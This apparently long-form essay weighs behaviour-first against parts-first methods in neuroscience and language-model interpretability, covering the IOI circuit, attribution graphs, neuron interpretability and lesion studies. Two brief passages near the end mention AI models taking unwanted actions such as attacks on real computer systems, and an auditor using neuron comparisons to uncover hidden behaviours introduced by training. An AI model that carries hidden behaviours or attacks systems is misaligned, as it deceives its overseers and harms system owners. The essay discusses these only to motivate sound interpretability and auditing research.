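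An owl hunting in the dark has to work out from sound alone whether its prey is to the left or the right. One cue is that a sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly earlier. In 1948, Lloyd Jeffress proposed an algorithm that could turn this time difference into a direction. It needs a row of neurons called coincidence detectors, each of which receives a signal from both ears and fires only when the two arrive together. The signals reach these neurons through delay lines, which are paths of different lengths. If a sound reaches the left ear 100 microseconds before the right, the two signals arrive together at the neuron whose path from the left ear takes 100 microseconds longer than its path from the right, and that neuron fires. A neighboring neuron with a different pair of paths responds to a different direction, so the position of the most active neuron indicates where the sound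 came from.

Jeffress's proposal gave researchers something specific to look for, and they largely found it in the barn owl. Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, describe how neurons in the owl's nucleus laminaris receive their input through axons of systematically varying length. Krakauer and colleagues find it hard to imagine that any amount of recording and staining alone would have led anyone to the same account. Without the algorithm, researchers would have had little reason to single out the varying axon lengths from the rest of the anatomy.

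Gerbils solve the same problem as owls with a different algorithm and a different circuit. For Krakauer and colleagues, this confirms that the levels are distinct, since one computational problem has two solutions. It also means that describing the problem is not enough to reveal which algorithm either animal uses. A researcher who assumed that Jeffress's success in owls extended to all animals would have looked for the wrong circuit in gerbils. Krakauer makes the same point to Rutt. Behavioral work narrows the possibilities to a few algorithms, and neural data can then show which one the animal uses.

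Mirror neurons are their example of what goes wrong when researchers skip the behavioral work. These cells were discovered in the premotor cortex of monkeys, an area that helps prepare movements. A mirror neuron fires when the monkey performs an action with a certain goal, such as picking up an apple, and also when the monkey sees another individual do the same. Many researchers reasoned that since the cell's activity reflects the monkey's own intention in the first case, it must reflect the other individual's intention in the second, and that the monkey therefore understands what the other is trying to do.

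The recordings show only that the same cells are active in both situations. A separate behavioral test would be needed to show that the monkey understands the other's intention, for example that it uses the intention to predict what the other will do next when the movement alone is ambiguous. One could then ask whether this understanding comes and goes with the cells' activity. Krakauer and colleagues object that the usual experiments used behavior only to make neurons fire and never tested a hypothesis about the behavior, so an interpretation was treated as a result. They add that patient studies, to the extent they have examined action understanding, do not support the mirror neuron account. They also see an instance of the mereological fallacy, which ascribes to a part what makes sense only for the whole, in this case ascribing understanding to a cell rather than to the monkey. Krakauer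 tells Rutt that mirror neurons have since "gone out of favor".

### What an engineer would ask about the chip

Krakauer and colleagues think the microprocessor study demonstrates their point, but they criticize what it treats as behavior. Ten seconds of a game that nobody is playing is only a fragment of activity, and in their view even a complete recording of a whole game with a player would not have revealed how the chip is organized. Such a recording contains endless patterns, with no indication of which ones matter.

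They say an engineer who wanted to copy the machine would begin with the game. The engineer would record the positions, shapes and colors of the figures on the screen over time, along with the scores and the responses to the joystick, and work out from these what the processor has to do. Only then would the engineer ask how the chip does it. For example, a score that rises by a fixed amount implies that some part of the chip does addition, which gives the engineer both a reason to look for an adder and a way to trigger it.

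This would probably get further than breaking transistors one by one, but I doubt it would be enough. The analysis describes what Donkey Kong requires, and most of that is in the program. A differently designed processor could run the same game with the same figures and scores, so the game contains few clues to the cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions. The engineer would have to compare many programs and notice that they all use the same small set of operations. This objection doesn't refute Krakauer and colleagues, who claim only that their proposal would make work on specific portions of the chip more productive.

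### From brains to AI

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) apply the argument to AI in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*. David Poeppel is an author of this paper, the one with Krakauer and the one with Adolfi, so it isn't independent support. But Vilas and colleagues work through the details for language models and find three weaknesses that neuroscientists would recognize.

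Many interpretability researchers treat finding the parts that affect a behavior as explaining it. They locate a neuron or a circuit by ablation or patching but do not specify how it works. Vilas and colleagues point to research on how GPT models recall facts. Researchers had identified middle MLP layers as carrying factual information, but a later study showed that this did not make those layers a reliable place to edit the facts. Vilas and colleagues suggest this may be because nobody had spelled out step by step how the model produces the answer, so the layers' role was guessed afterward. They cite the IOI circuit, by contrast, as a good example of dividing a mechanism into parts that each have a function.

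They also criticize researchers for choosing a level of description out of habit. Some looked for meaningful units among single neurons because earlier studies had done so, until evidence suggested that networks may spread a feature over many neurons. Neuroscientists who study speech had a better reason for their choice, because theories of speech recognition had long held that a listener must cut the stream of sound into segments. To find out how the brain does this, researchers studied rhythms in whole groups of neurons instead of the wiring of individual circuits, and this approach proved productive.

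The remaining weakness is in bottom-up research, which aims to describe a network's smallest parts without a prior theory and work upward. Vilas and colleagues argue that researchers still choose which parts to examine, what to perturb and which responses to count, and then interpret the results with human concepts. Leaving the assumptions behind these choices unstated makes them harder to test. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) similarly notes that even current "unsupervised" methods, which look for structure without labels from the researcher, assume what kind of component to look for, and that the analysis will fail if the assumption is wrong.

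Vilas and colleagues recommend working at all levels at once, rather than always starting with behavior, so that findings at each level limit what is plausible at the others. They think that neuroscientists on both sides promised too much. They add a fourth level to Marr's three, for the basic operations that make up an algorithm. Their worked example is factual recall. The table compares it with IOI, using the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the IOI entries.

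| Level | Factual recall | IOI |
|---|---|---|
| Computational problem | Given a subject and a relation (France, capital), return the attribute (Paris) | Given two people and a giver, return the other person |
| Algorithm | Raise the scores of attributes linked to the subject, to the relation and to both; combine the scores; return the highest | Find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, return the one that remains |
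| Basic operations | Memories that detect a pattern and return the information stored with it | Detecting a repeat, suppressing a name, copying a name |
| Implementation | MLP blocks or attention layers | Attention heads in seven classes |

### The IOI sentence before any patching

A behavioral analysis of IOI would start by questioning the first row. Vilas and colleagues distinguish an observable behavior from the capacity behind it. A network that sorts pictures of animals from pictures of objects may have learned a general concept of an animal, or it may rely on the backgrounds, because the animal pictures in its training data tended to include grass. Likewise, GPT-2 Small's success on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" does not show that it has identified who gives and who receives.

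At least three rules produce "Mary" here. The model could choose the name that occurs only once, any name other than the last one mentioned, or the person who is not giving. These rules always give the same answer on the standard IOI sentences, so testing on those sentences can't separate them, but two additional sentences can.

| Sentence | The name that occurs once | Not the last name mentioned | The person who is not giving |
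|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| Mary was tired and Mary was hungry, so John gave an apple to | John | Mary | Mary |
| John was cheerful, and when John saw Mary he gave an apple to | Mary | John | Mary |

A real test would need many sentences of each type, with varied names and wording, because a bias toward certain names or an unusual sentence could also affect the model's answers. The test would take little effort and no access to the model's internals. If the model answered "John" to most sentences like the second, the researcher would know before patching anything that "indirect object identification" describes the sentences better than it describes what the model does.

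The results of Wang and colleagues already contain a clue of this kind. Repeating Mary's name in an extra sentence made the model err far more often, so repetition matters. But the model still erred in fewer than a quarter of cases, even though both names now occurred twice before the blank. A model that used only repetition, and gave both repeats equal weight, would have guessed wrong about half the time. Something else in the sentence still favored the right answer, and a behavioral study could find out what by changing the order of the names and the distance between them.

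The next step would be to find where the behavior breaks down. Vilas and colleagues recommend looking for conditions that produce, prevent or alter a behavior, because an account of the mechanism should predict all of these. They note that a model may fail to recall a fact because it never learned it or because the prompt has an unhelpful form, and that a good account should distinguish these failures. For IOI, the researcher might add a third person, put a long passage between the names and the gift, or replace the second "John" with "the boy". The last change removes the repetition but leaves the giver recognizable, so a model should lose its preference for "Mary" if it follows the repetition rule, but not if it keeps track of the giver.

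The researcher can then choose corrupt sentences for patching that would test the surviving rules. If repetition seems to matter, a useful corrupt sentence removes the repeat and changes as little else as possible. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make a similar recommendation in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They distinguish a component's causal relevance, which an intervention can establish by changing the behavior, from its causal role, which is the operation it performs. To identify the role, researchers should first state the operation, then derive from it where an effect should appear and which later quantities should change or stay the same.

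Vilas and colleagues also ask for severe tests, which a wrong explanation would probably fail. They suggest trying a method on systems whose design is known to see how likely it is to reveal that a supposed mechanism is absent. For IOI, one could build a small network that avoids the last name mentioned. It would complete every standard sentence correctly. If a researcher using the usual procedure reported heads that detect repeated names in this network, the same finding in GPT-2 would be weak evidence that GPT-2 has such heads.

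Last, the researcher should state which inputs and models the explanation is meant to cover. It might cover only sentences about gifts, or any sentence with two people and a repeated name. It might apply to GPT-2 Small as OpenAI trained it, to the same design trained again from a different random start, or to transformers in general. Vilas and colleagues complain that researchers often don't say.

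Wang and colleagues did some of this work before they began, by fixing the sentences and the correct answers and measuring how reliably the model chose them. But they learned about the role of repetition by examining the model's internals, and only then made their prediction about the extra sentence. This reversed the order Krakauer and colleagues recommend, and it worked. Testing a few dozen sentences could have suggested the repetition rule in an afternoon, but patching could suggest it too. I think there is therefore a good argument that analyzing behavior first saves time, and a weaker one that it is necessary.

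Recent work suggests that interpretability researchers have followed only part of the advice. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note that researchers use behavior mostly to measure the effects of ablation, patching and steering. They recommend studies that map unexpected behavior in unusual cases, patterns of breakdown and other "signatures" of particular algorithms. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) similarly argues that carefully structured prompts can reveal something about a model's algorithm, which mechanistic work can in principle trace to specific computations. Yet *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, defines behavioral interpretability as the study of input–output pairs from a finite test set, with the model treated as a black box. This definition is accurate, but it omits the purpose that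 matters to Krakauer and colleagues, which is to choose inputs on which rival algorithms would give different outputs.

Even well-chosen inputs may not reveal how a model produces its answers. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns that two systems can produce similar outputs through different internal computations, so similar behavior can make their mechanisms look more alike than they are. A model that answered "Mary" to all three sentences in the table might still be using any of several methods to identify the giver.

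### Bickle's objection

John Bickle, a philosopher of neuroscience, defends "ruthless reductionism", the view that experiments on cells and molecules can explain behavior directly. In *The first two decades of CREB-memory research* (2021), he presents the study of a protein called CREB as a success of this approach. Researchers used molecular interventions to link CREB to memory consolidation, by which new memories become lasting, and to memory allocation, the selection of neurons to store a particular memory. They did this without first settling on an algorithm for memory. In *Revolutions in Neuroscience* (2016), Bickle credits new tools with setting off revolutions in the field. On this view, Krakauer and colleagues get the history wrong when they treat enthusiasm for tools as a distraction, because tools drove the field's major advances.

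The record of CREB research refutes the idea that researchers need a detailed theory of a behavior before they can learn anything useful about its causes. Krakauer and colleagues can accept this, because they grant that interventions establish causes. They would add that CREB research still depends on behavioral concepts. A molecular experiment can bear on consolidation only because researchers already distinguish new memories from lasting ones and can test for the difference. The remaining dispute is whether a chain of causes from molecule to behavior explains the behavior. By the robot standard it does not, because knowing that lasting memories require a protein would not help anyone program a machine that decides what to remember. But that chain may be exactly what a physician needs to treat a memory disorder.

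*Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* offers a better argument for Bickle's side than the list of successes. It argues that work on components can correct mistaken ideas about the whole, even if the explanation eventually lies at a higher level. For example, the gerbil's neural circuit showed that Jeffress's algorithm was not the only solution. But the paper's main examples of success, the electrical impulse in neurons and the lasting strengthening of connections between them, explain neural processes, and neither by itself explains a behavior. Another paper sympathetic to this research, *New research tools suggest a “levels-less” image of the behaving organism*, concedes that scientists who manipulate components one at a time may overlook important parts of a complex system. Bickle's objection therefore seems strongest when a researcher wants control. A researcher who only wants to stop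 a language model from completing IOI sentences can do so by ablation, without any account of the algorithm.

### Buzsáki's objection

The neuroscientist György Buzsáki makes a more fundamental objection, that behaviors may be the wrong starting point. In Brain Inspired's *György Buzsáki and David Poeppel (Archive BI 84)* (2026), a podcast debate, he contrasts neuroscience with physics, chemistry and genetics, which developed their own vocabularies. Neuroscientists instead took existing words such as "memory", "emotion" and "imagination" and looked for the mechanism behind each. But people coined these words long before anyone studied neurons, and Buzsáki sees "little guarantee that these terms correspond to circumscribed brain mechanisms". He would start with a well-defined pattern of brain activity and ask what it contributes to behavior.

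Poeppel and Adolfi describe the dispute as a choice between asking "What is a mechanism for X?" and "What is Y a mechanism for?" They test the second question on the barn owl. It is hard to see why anyone would carefully measure the systematically varying lengths of the axons that carry input to neurons in the nucleus laminaris without already having a behavior, such as sound localization, in mind. Poeppel and Adolfi find the same dependence on behavior in Buzsáki's own work on sharp wave ripples, a pattern of activity in the hippocampus. Buzsáki describes the pattern in physical terms but explains its purpose using psychological ideas, such as exploring options and predicting possible outcomes.

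They also think he chose an easy example to criticize. "Greed" may correspond to nothing in particular in the brain, but psychologists and linguists have long since replaced everyday words with more precise units. Researchers who study spoken language use units such as the syllable, which are supported by evidence from comparisons of languages, children's speech and brain injuries. Experiments have also found brain activity that corresponds to some of these units.

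Poeppel and Adolfi show convincingly that everyone who starts from the parts already has ideas about behavior, but not that those ideas are right. The example of the syllable suggests that a category needs support from many separate lines of evidence. "Indirect object identification" has no such support. Linguists have good reasons to distinguish indirect objects in English, but GPT-2 Small learned only to predict the next token. None of the heads that Wang and colleagues describe needs to represent a giver, a recipient or an indirect object, because the circuit works by discarding the repeated name. To this extent the circuit supports Buzsáki's view, since the researchers chose a category from grammar and found parts that do not match it.

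A behavior-first researcher can accept this and treat the category as one more hypothesis. Hu and colleagues likewise want researchers to treat the choice of neurons, heads or circuits as a hypothesis, and to revise it if a stable pattern turns up at another level. The researcher can use the sentences about Mary and John to test the grammatical category without looking inside the model, and if it fails, look for a better one, such as "names that occur once". Williams and colleagues would not expect either category to be the one correct description, because they argue that the best way to divide a system depends on what the researcher wants to predict, explain or change.

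## The case for starting from the parts of an artificial network

Buzsáki's advice to start from the parts is much easier to follow in an artificial network than in a brain. In his essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, says he knows little about neuroscience but was struck by how much easier artificial networks are to study. He urges researchers to exploit the advantages "as ruthlessly as possible".

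### Recordings, weights and interventions

The essay begins with recording, which is easier in artificial networks than in brains. Neuroscientists can record from a limited number of neurons, have limited control over which ones, and can present only so many stimuli. Interpretability researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like. These recordings contain no noise, and unlike synapses, the network's connections do not fatigue with use.

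Researchers also know all the weights in an artificial network, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. Many neuroscientists hope to map an entire connectome, the wiring diagram of a brain, but even a complete map would not give them the weights. In the fruit fly study, for instance, the weights had to be calculated. GPT-2's weights are in a file that anyone can download.

Interventions are also exact and repeatable. A researcher can change the output of one attention head at one word, run the network, then undo the change and try another head. Two laboratories can run the same experiment on identical copies of GPT-2, which they can't do with rats because each rat's brain is different.

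Jonas and Kording had nearly all of this for their microprocessor, and it did not lead them to an explanation of the chip. Full access is therefore not enough. But they tried only a limited set of methods. They did not copy activity from one run into another, compare programs that differed in a single instruction, or examine the program itself. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's parameters to a compiled computer program and its architecture to the machine that runs it. By this comparison, an interpretability researcher can read the code of Donkey Kong as well as the transistors. These points are a fair reply to the claim that access can never suffice, but defenders of the parts-first view still have to find methods that do better.

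### Which lesion problems disappear

Most circuit research uses frozen networks, whose weights no longer change. Freezing removes several, but not all, of the problems with lesion studies in brains.

| Problem | In a brain | In a frozen network |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Silencing spreads beyond the target or leaves part of it active | The researcher changes exactly the chosen component |
| Timing | Drugs and cooling take minutes to work and longer to wear off | The change lasts for one run and leaves no trace |
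| Adaptation | The brain slowly reorganizes after a lesion | The weights stay the same |
| Earlier damage | A patient may have had small unnoticed strokes | Every run starts from the same weights |
| Noise | Recordings of the same stimulus vary | The same input gives the same activity, apart from rounding |
| Choice of inputs | The result depends on the task | The problem remains |
| Choice of measure | A coarse measure misses subtle deficits | The problem remains |
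| Response of other parts | Damage can alter activity in distant regions | Later components receive altered inputs and respond to them |

Even with better instruments, the results depend on which inputs researchers choose, because a head that contributes nothing to sentences about gifts could still be essential for other text. Researchers can partly avoid choosing a measure by recording how an ablation changes the probabilities of all possible next words, not just the difference between "Mary" and "John". But they still have to average the change over some collection of text, and a part that matters only for a rare kind of sentence will hardly affect the average.

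The response of other parts is the hardest of the three to deal with. Later components may even compensate for an ablated one, which is called self-repair. Researchers can look for compensation by ablating components together. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form only 10,296 pairs, which a computer can test, but they form 487,344 groups of three, and the number of larger groups soon becomes unmanageable.

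An exact intervention can also have a complicated effect. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's activity to change its behavior. At each of four strengths, the vector steered the model for a different task. Anyone who tested it at only one strength would have given it the wrong label, or at least a very incomplete one.

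### Describing the parts without a task in mind

Researchers who start from the parts hope to avoid choosing a task. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes the aim as breaking a network into components that are easier to understand than the whole, learning what each does and how they interact, and then reasoning about the behavior of the entire network. If this worked, nobody would need to look for an IOI circuit, because researchers could work out how GPT-2 completes the sentence about Mary and John from a general description of its parts.

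The best argument for this approach is that people are bad at guessing what a network has learned. In the opening essay of a joint report by five organizations, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath say that mechanisms in AI models are often complex and surprising, so researchers need a way to observe them with as few assumptions as possible. They compare this to the cataloguing of finch beaks that inspired the theory of evolution. Researchers then form hypotheses and test them with more targeted experiments. The essay also credits behavioral research with important findings, for example that language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt.

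Vilas and colleagues objected that bottom-up researchers still choose which parts to examine, and this choice has caused problems. Attention heads and MLP blocks are easy to identify, but each plays many unrelated roles. An MLP block consists of thousands of neurons, each producing a single number, and neurons seemed like the natural smaller unit. But many neurons appeared to be polysemantic, meaning they responded to unrelated things. The most famous one, in an image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

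The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers responded by training a second network to translate the neurons' activity into "features". There are usually far more features than neurons, but only a few are active at once. Many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a word that rhymes with "it".

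### Attribution graphs

The most developed parts-first method uses such features to trace how a model produced a particular word. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on a single prompt and their effects on one another and on the output.

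To build one, the researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder to replace the model's MLP blocks. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the outputs of the MLP blocks from that layer onward. They train it to reproduce the original blocks' outputs, with a penalty for using many features at once. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

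The replacement is imperfect. In a small 18-layer model, the best transcoder led to the same next word as the original only about half the time, on prompts chosen to exclude very easy predictions. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add "error nodes" that make up the difference. They also fix the attention patterns, the weights that heads assign to earlier tokens, at their values in the original model. With these corrections, the output matches the original exactly, and the direct effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

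effect of s on t = (activity of s) × (connection strength from s to t)

A feature's input is the sum of the effects that reach it. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 from a feature for Texas, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from a feature for naming a capital, and −0.7 from everything else. Its input is 2.5, and it becomes active if that exceeds its threshold. A researcher can see how much each source contributed without ablating anything.

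A graph of all these effects can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes that most influence the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20 percent of the explanation. They then group related features by hand. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they test it by suppressing or exciting the same features in the original model.

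Lindsey and colleagues prompted Haiku for "the capital of the state containing Dallas". A model could have memorized the answer, but Haiku's graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. The researchers then used a similar prompt about Oakland to find features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step.

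Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the published examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a representative sample, and add that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Some of the failures are predictable. Because the method takes attention patterns as given, it cannot explain why a head attended to one word rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". Haiku completes it with "Sally", and the graph connects the two occurrences of the name but does not show that a head attended to the first because it followed "Aunt". The same limitation would hide the central step of the IOI circuit, in which some heads reduce other heads' attention to "John". In other cases,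 the error nodes account for so much of the computation that the researchers cannot trace it back to the prompt.

### From one prompt to a general claim

A researcher can build an attribution graph without a dataset of similar sentences or a label such as "indirect object identification". The researcher still chooses a prompt and a word to explain, but does not have to decide which other prompts belong with it. However, the graph describes only that prompt. In the joint report, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen call the graphs "execution traces". A trace can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it does not directly show how the model computes x + y. To learn that, a researcher has to study many related prompts, and deciding which prompts are related means choosing a task again.

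Researchers who work with features still have to make this decision themselves. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature was active on only some. Features also became narrower as the transcoder grew. The researchers often deal with this by grouping features according to their role on the prompt. For example, in a prompt whose answer was the acronym "DAG", they combined three features for the word "digital" because only its first letter mattered there. The same grouping might make no sense on a prompt about electronics.

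Ameisen and colleagues also tried to do without prompts by reading the fixed connection strengths between features, which apply to every input. Most of these were hard to understand. One reason is interference, in which two features that are never active together still have a strong connection. Such a connection has no effect on what the model does. To remove these connections, a researcher can check which features are active together on a large body of text, or consider only the features active in a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues used the second method for addition, running Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and keeping the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the connections between these features made sense. Some features tracked the last digit of the answer, others tracked its approximate size, and later features combined the two.

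This is an impressive result for a parts-first method, but the researchers obtained it by choosing a task. Knowing the task also helped them name the parts. From examples of ordinary text, they had thought one feature detected sums ending in 5. Plotting its activity on every addition problem showed that it responded only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. They made many such mistakes even though anyone can check the answer to an addition problem, and they expect the problem to be worse with vaguer subjects, such as a model's reasons for refusing a request.

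The graphs normally show only active features, but a model may answer a question because something has switched off its features for declining to answer. To find these inactive features, the researchers compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". What they could find depended on the prompts they chose to compare, just as results in activation patching depend on the choice of corrupt sentence.

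### The evidence on single neurons

Much of this difficulty comes from the replacement model. If single neurons were understandable, researchers could describe the original network directly, and several recent studies suggest that they largely can. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as the features of sparse autoencoders, the most common kind of translation network.

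In October, Cammarata made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped popularize the idea of superposition, now thinks that idea was a misreading. Since a neuron's output can be positive or negative, Cammarata counts the two signs, or "poles", separately. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

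Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and thinks many neurons only seemed to have unrelated jobs. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to respond to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron would find the combination arbitrary. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the 90 percent depends on the threshold for weak activity and on what counts as a single job.

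Anthropic published a separate study in November. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented something related to the fact.

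Some evidence suggests that descriptions of neurons predict what the neurons do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied in another Qwen model. Given only the description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The study also found that some neurons really are polysemantic.

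These results make the parts-first view much more plausible. Unlike the label "name mover head", a description that holds across ordinary text is not tied to one template. Starting from the parts can also lead researchers to behaviors they did not choose to study. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared models' neurons before and after additional training, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviors the training had introduced. A researcher who started from a list of tasks would have had to guess those behaviors first.

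These studies do not yet describe a network without reference to tasks. They all concern MLP neurons, whereas the heads that Wang and colleagues found work through attention. Even when researchers know that a neuron adds "John", they still have to run the sentence about Mary and John through the network to learn whether the neuron helps to complete it.

The number of neurons is another obstacle. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations they examined raised the model's average prediction error by only 2.9 percent. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same limit to 23 models but did not test Cammarata's figure of 90 percent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but the number needed on each token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest.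 Nobody can read that many descriptions for every token, so a researcher has to select the neurons that matter for some purpose.

The choice of text matters too, because a neuron's description may be accurate for ordinary text and still omit what the neuron does in unexpected situations. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, notes that an original purpose of interpretability was to explain and anticipate harmful behavior in such situations.

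Meanwhile, two prominent teams have moved away from describing whole networks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey's reasons include a growing need to find out why models have taken unwanted actions, such as attacks on real computer systems. That need is urgent, but it does not show that a complete description is impossible. But these investigations start from a behavior that someone has already noticed, so researchers again have to decide which other cases count as the same behavior.

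## Whether removing a part reveals what it does

Whether researchers start from a behavior or from the parts, they test a part by removing it and measuring what changes. But the rest of the system reacts to the removal, and the measurement includes that reaction. In rats and songbirds, the reaction can be so strong that briefly silencing a brain area disrupts a skill the animals would keep if the area were permanently removed.

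### A skill that survives damage but not silencing

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, studied rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for water. Each rat had developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. The same laboratory had already found that rats with lesions to motor cortex, an area that helps control movement, still performed the task normally when first tested 5 to 10 days after the damage.

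Silencing the area had a different effect from destroying it. The team injected muscimol, a drug that strengthens inhibition, into the part of motor cortex that controls the paw. All five rats had severe trouble with the task, and their paw movements lost their usual form. Two later received larger doses and then pressed the lever only a few times, earning no water. The drug reached far less tissue than the earlier lesions had destroyed, so the amount of tissue affected cannot explain the difference.

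One rat received both treatments, apparently by accident. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, Bence Ölveczky, who led the laboratory, damaged the rat's motor cortex while injecting the drug and decided to destroy that part with a toxin. The rat had lost the skill under the lowest dose of muscimol given to any rat in the group. Ten days after the lesion, with no practice in between, it pressed the lever as well as before. This is only one animal, but the comparison between the two groups of rats supports the same conclusion.

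Five other rats also failed at the task when the researchers used light to stimulate motor cortex, even though the stimulation was too weak to move a resting animal's paw.

Neuroscientists usually explain recovery after a lesion as the animal relearning the skill through practice with the tissue it has left. They often prefer transient inactivation because it leaves no time for relearning. Otchy and colleagues chose the lever task because they could rule out practice by withholding the lever. They could not have done this with vision, since a rat with a damaged visual area practices seeing all day. They concluded that the skill did not depend on motor cortex, and that suddenly silencing motor cortex had disturbed other circuits that the skill did depend on.

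### What happens downstream of the silenced area

Nobody had mapped the circuits that store the lever skill, so the team could not observe this disturbance directly in rats. They turned to male zebra finches, which use a well-known set of brain areas to sing a fixed courtship song. One of these areas, HVC, generates the song's timing, and another, Nif, sends excitatory signals to HVC.

The team destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. None of them sang on the first day, and when they resumed two days after surgery, their songs were close to the originals. Five other birds received muscimol in Nif. They usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds, or of adults that have lost HVC. The same dose given a fraction of a millimeter above Nif, closer to HVC, did not affect the song, which makes it unlikely that the drug had leaked into HVC.

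To see what HVC was doing, the researchers recorded from it while destroying Nif on one side. Their main analysis covers four birds in which the lesion removed more than 80 percent of Nif. HVC's background activity fell immediately and recovered over the following hours. Some of the first songs were badly degraded, and even during songs that sounded roughly right, HVC's activity followed a very different pattern. The song was reliably back to normal by the second day. By the third, HVC's activity differed from the original no more than it would have drifted without the lesion. These birds sang while they recovered, so practice could have helped, but the timing of HVC's activity recovered mostly overnight, and the birds with lesions on both sides recovered without having sung at all.

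The paper explains the recovery with a computer model in which HVC is a chain of neurons, each triggering the next. Input from Nif helps each neuron reach the level at which it fires. When this input suddenly disappears, activity moves down the chain more slowly and often dies out before the end. Each model neuron then gradually becomes easier to trigger until its usual firing rate returns, and the chain runs to the end again. Real birds also sang more slowly and broke off more often just after losing Nif, as the model predicted. The paper acknowledges that other mechanisms could produce the same recovery.

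Otchy and colleagues therefore distinguish two roles. A circuit is permissive if a behavior needs its activity at that moment but no essential information from it. It is instructive if it supplies information or a computation that the behavior depends on and that is not available elsewhere. Nif seems to be permissive for singing a song the bird already knows, but it is probably instructive for learning the song, just as rats need motor cortex to learn the lever task. So an animal may need an area to learn a skill even if it can later perform the skill without that area.

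The neurobiologist Richard Mooney told Scientific American that researchers should be especially careful when they use transient methods to map entirely new circuits, because they have no earlier knowledge to check the result against. Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, was not surprised by the discrepancy and said that any one manipulation may give only partial information.

Lesions have the opposite problem, since an animal can perform normally afterward even if its brain no longer works as it did before. In a later experiment on adult zebra finches, neuroscientists permanently muted the inhibitory neurons within HVC itself. The songs became unrecognizable within weeks, then returned almost to their original form after 40 to 70 days. But recordings made in the dark at about 70 days showed that HVC neurons were still firing less than in control birds, while neurons in the next area,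 RA, were firing more. The birds recovered even without an area that young birds need for learning to sing, which suggests that they were not simply relearning the song in the usual way.

### Ablation without recovery

Ablating part of a frozen network resembles an injection of muscimol more than a lesion. Training adjusted the later components' weights to a certain input. The ablation changes that input abruptly, and because the weights are frozen, the later components cannot adapt as a brain can in the days after a lesion. If GPT-2 fails after an ablation, the missing component may have supplied information the task requires, or the later components may only have needed their usual input to function at all.

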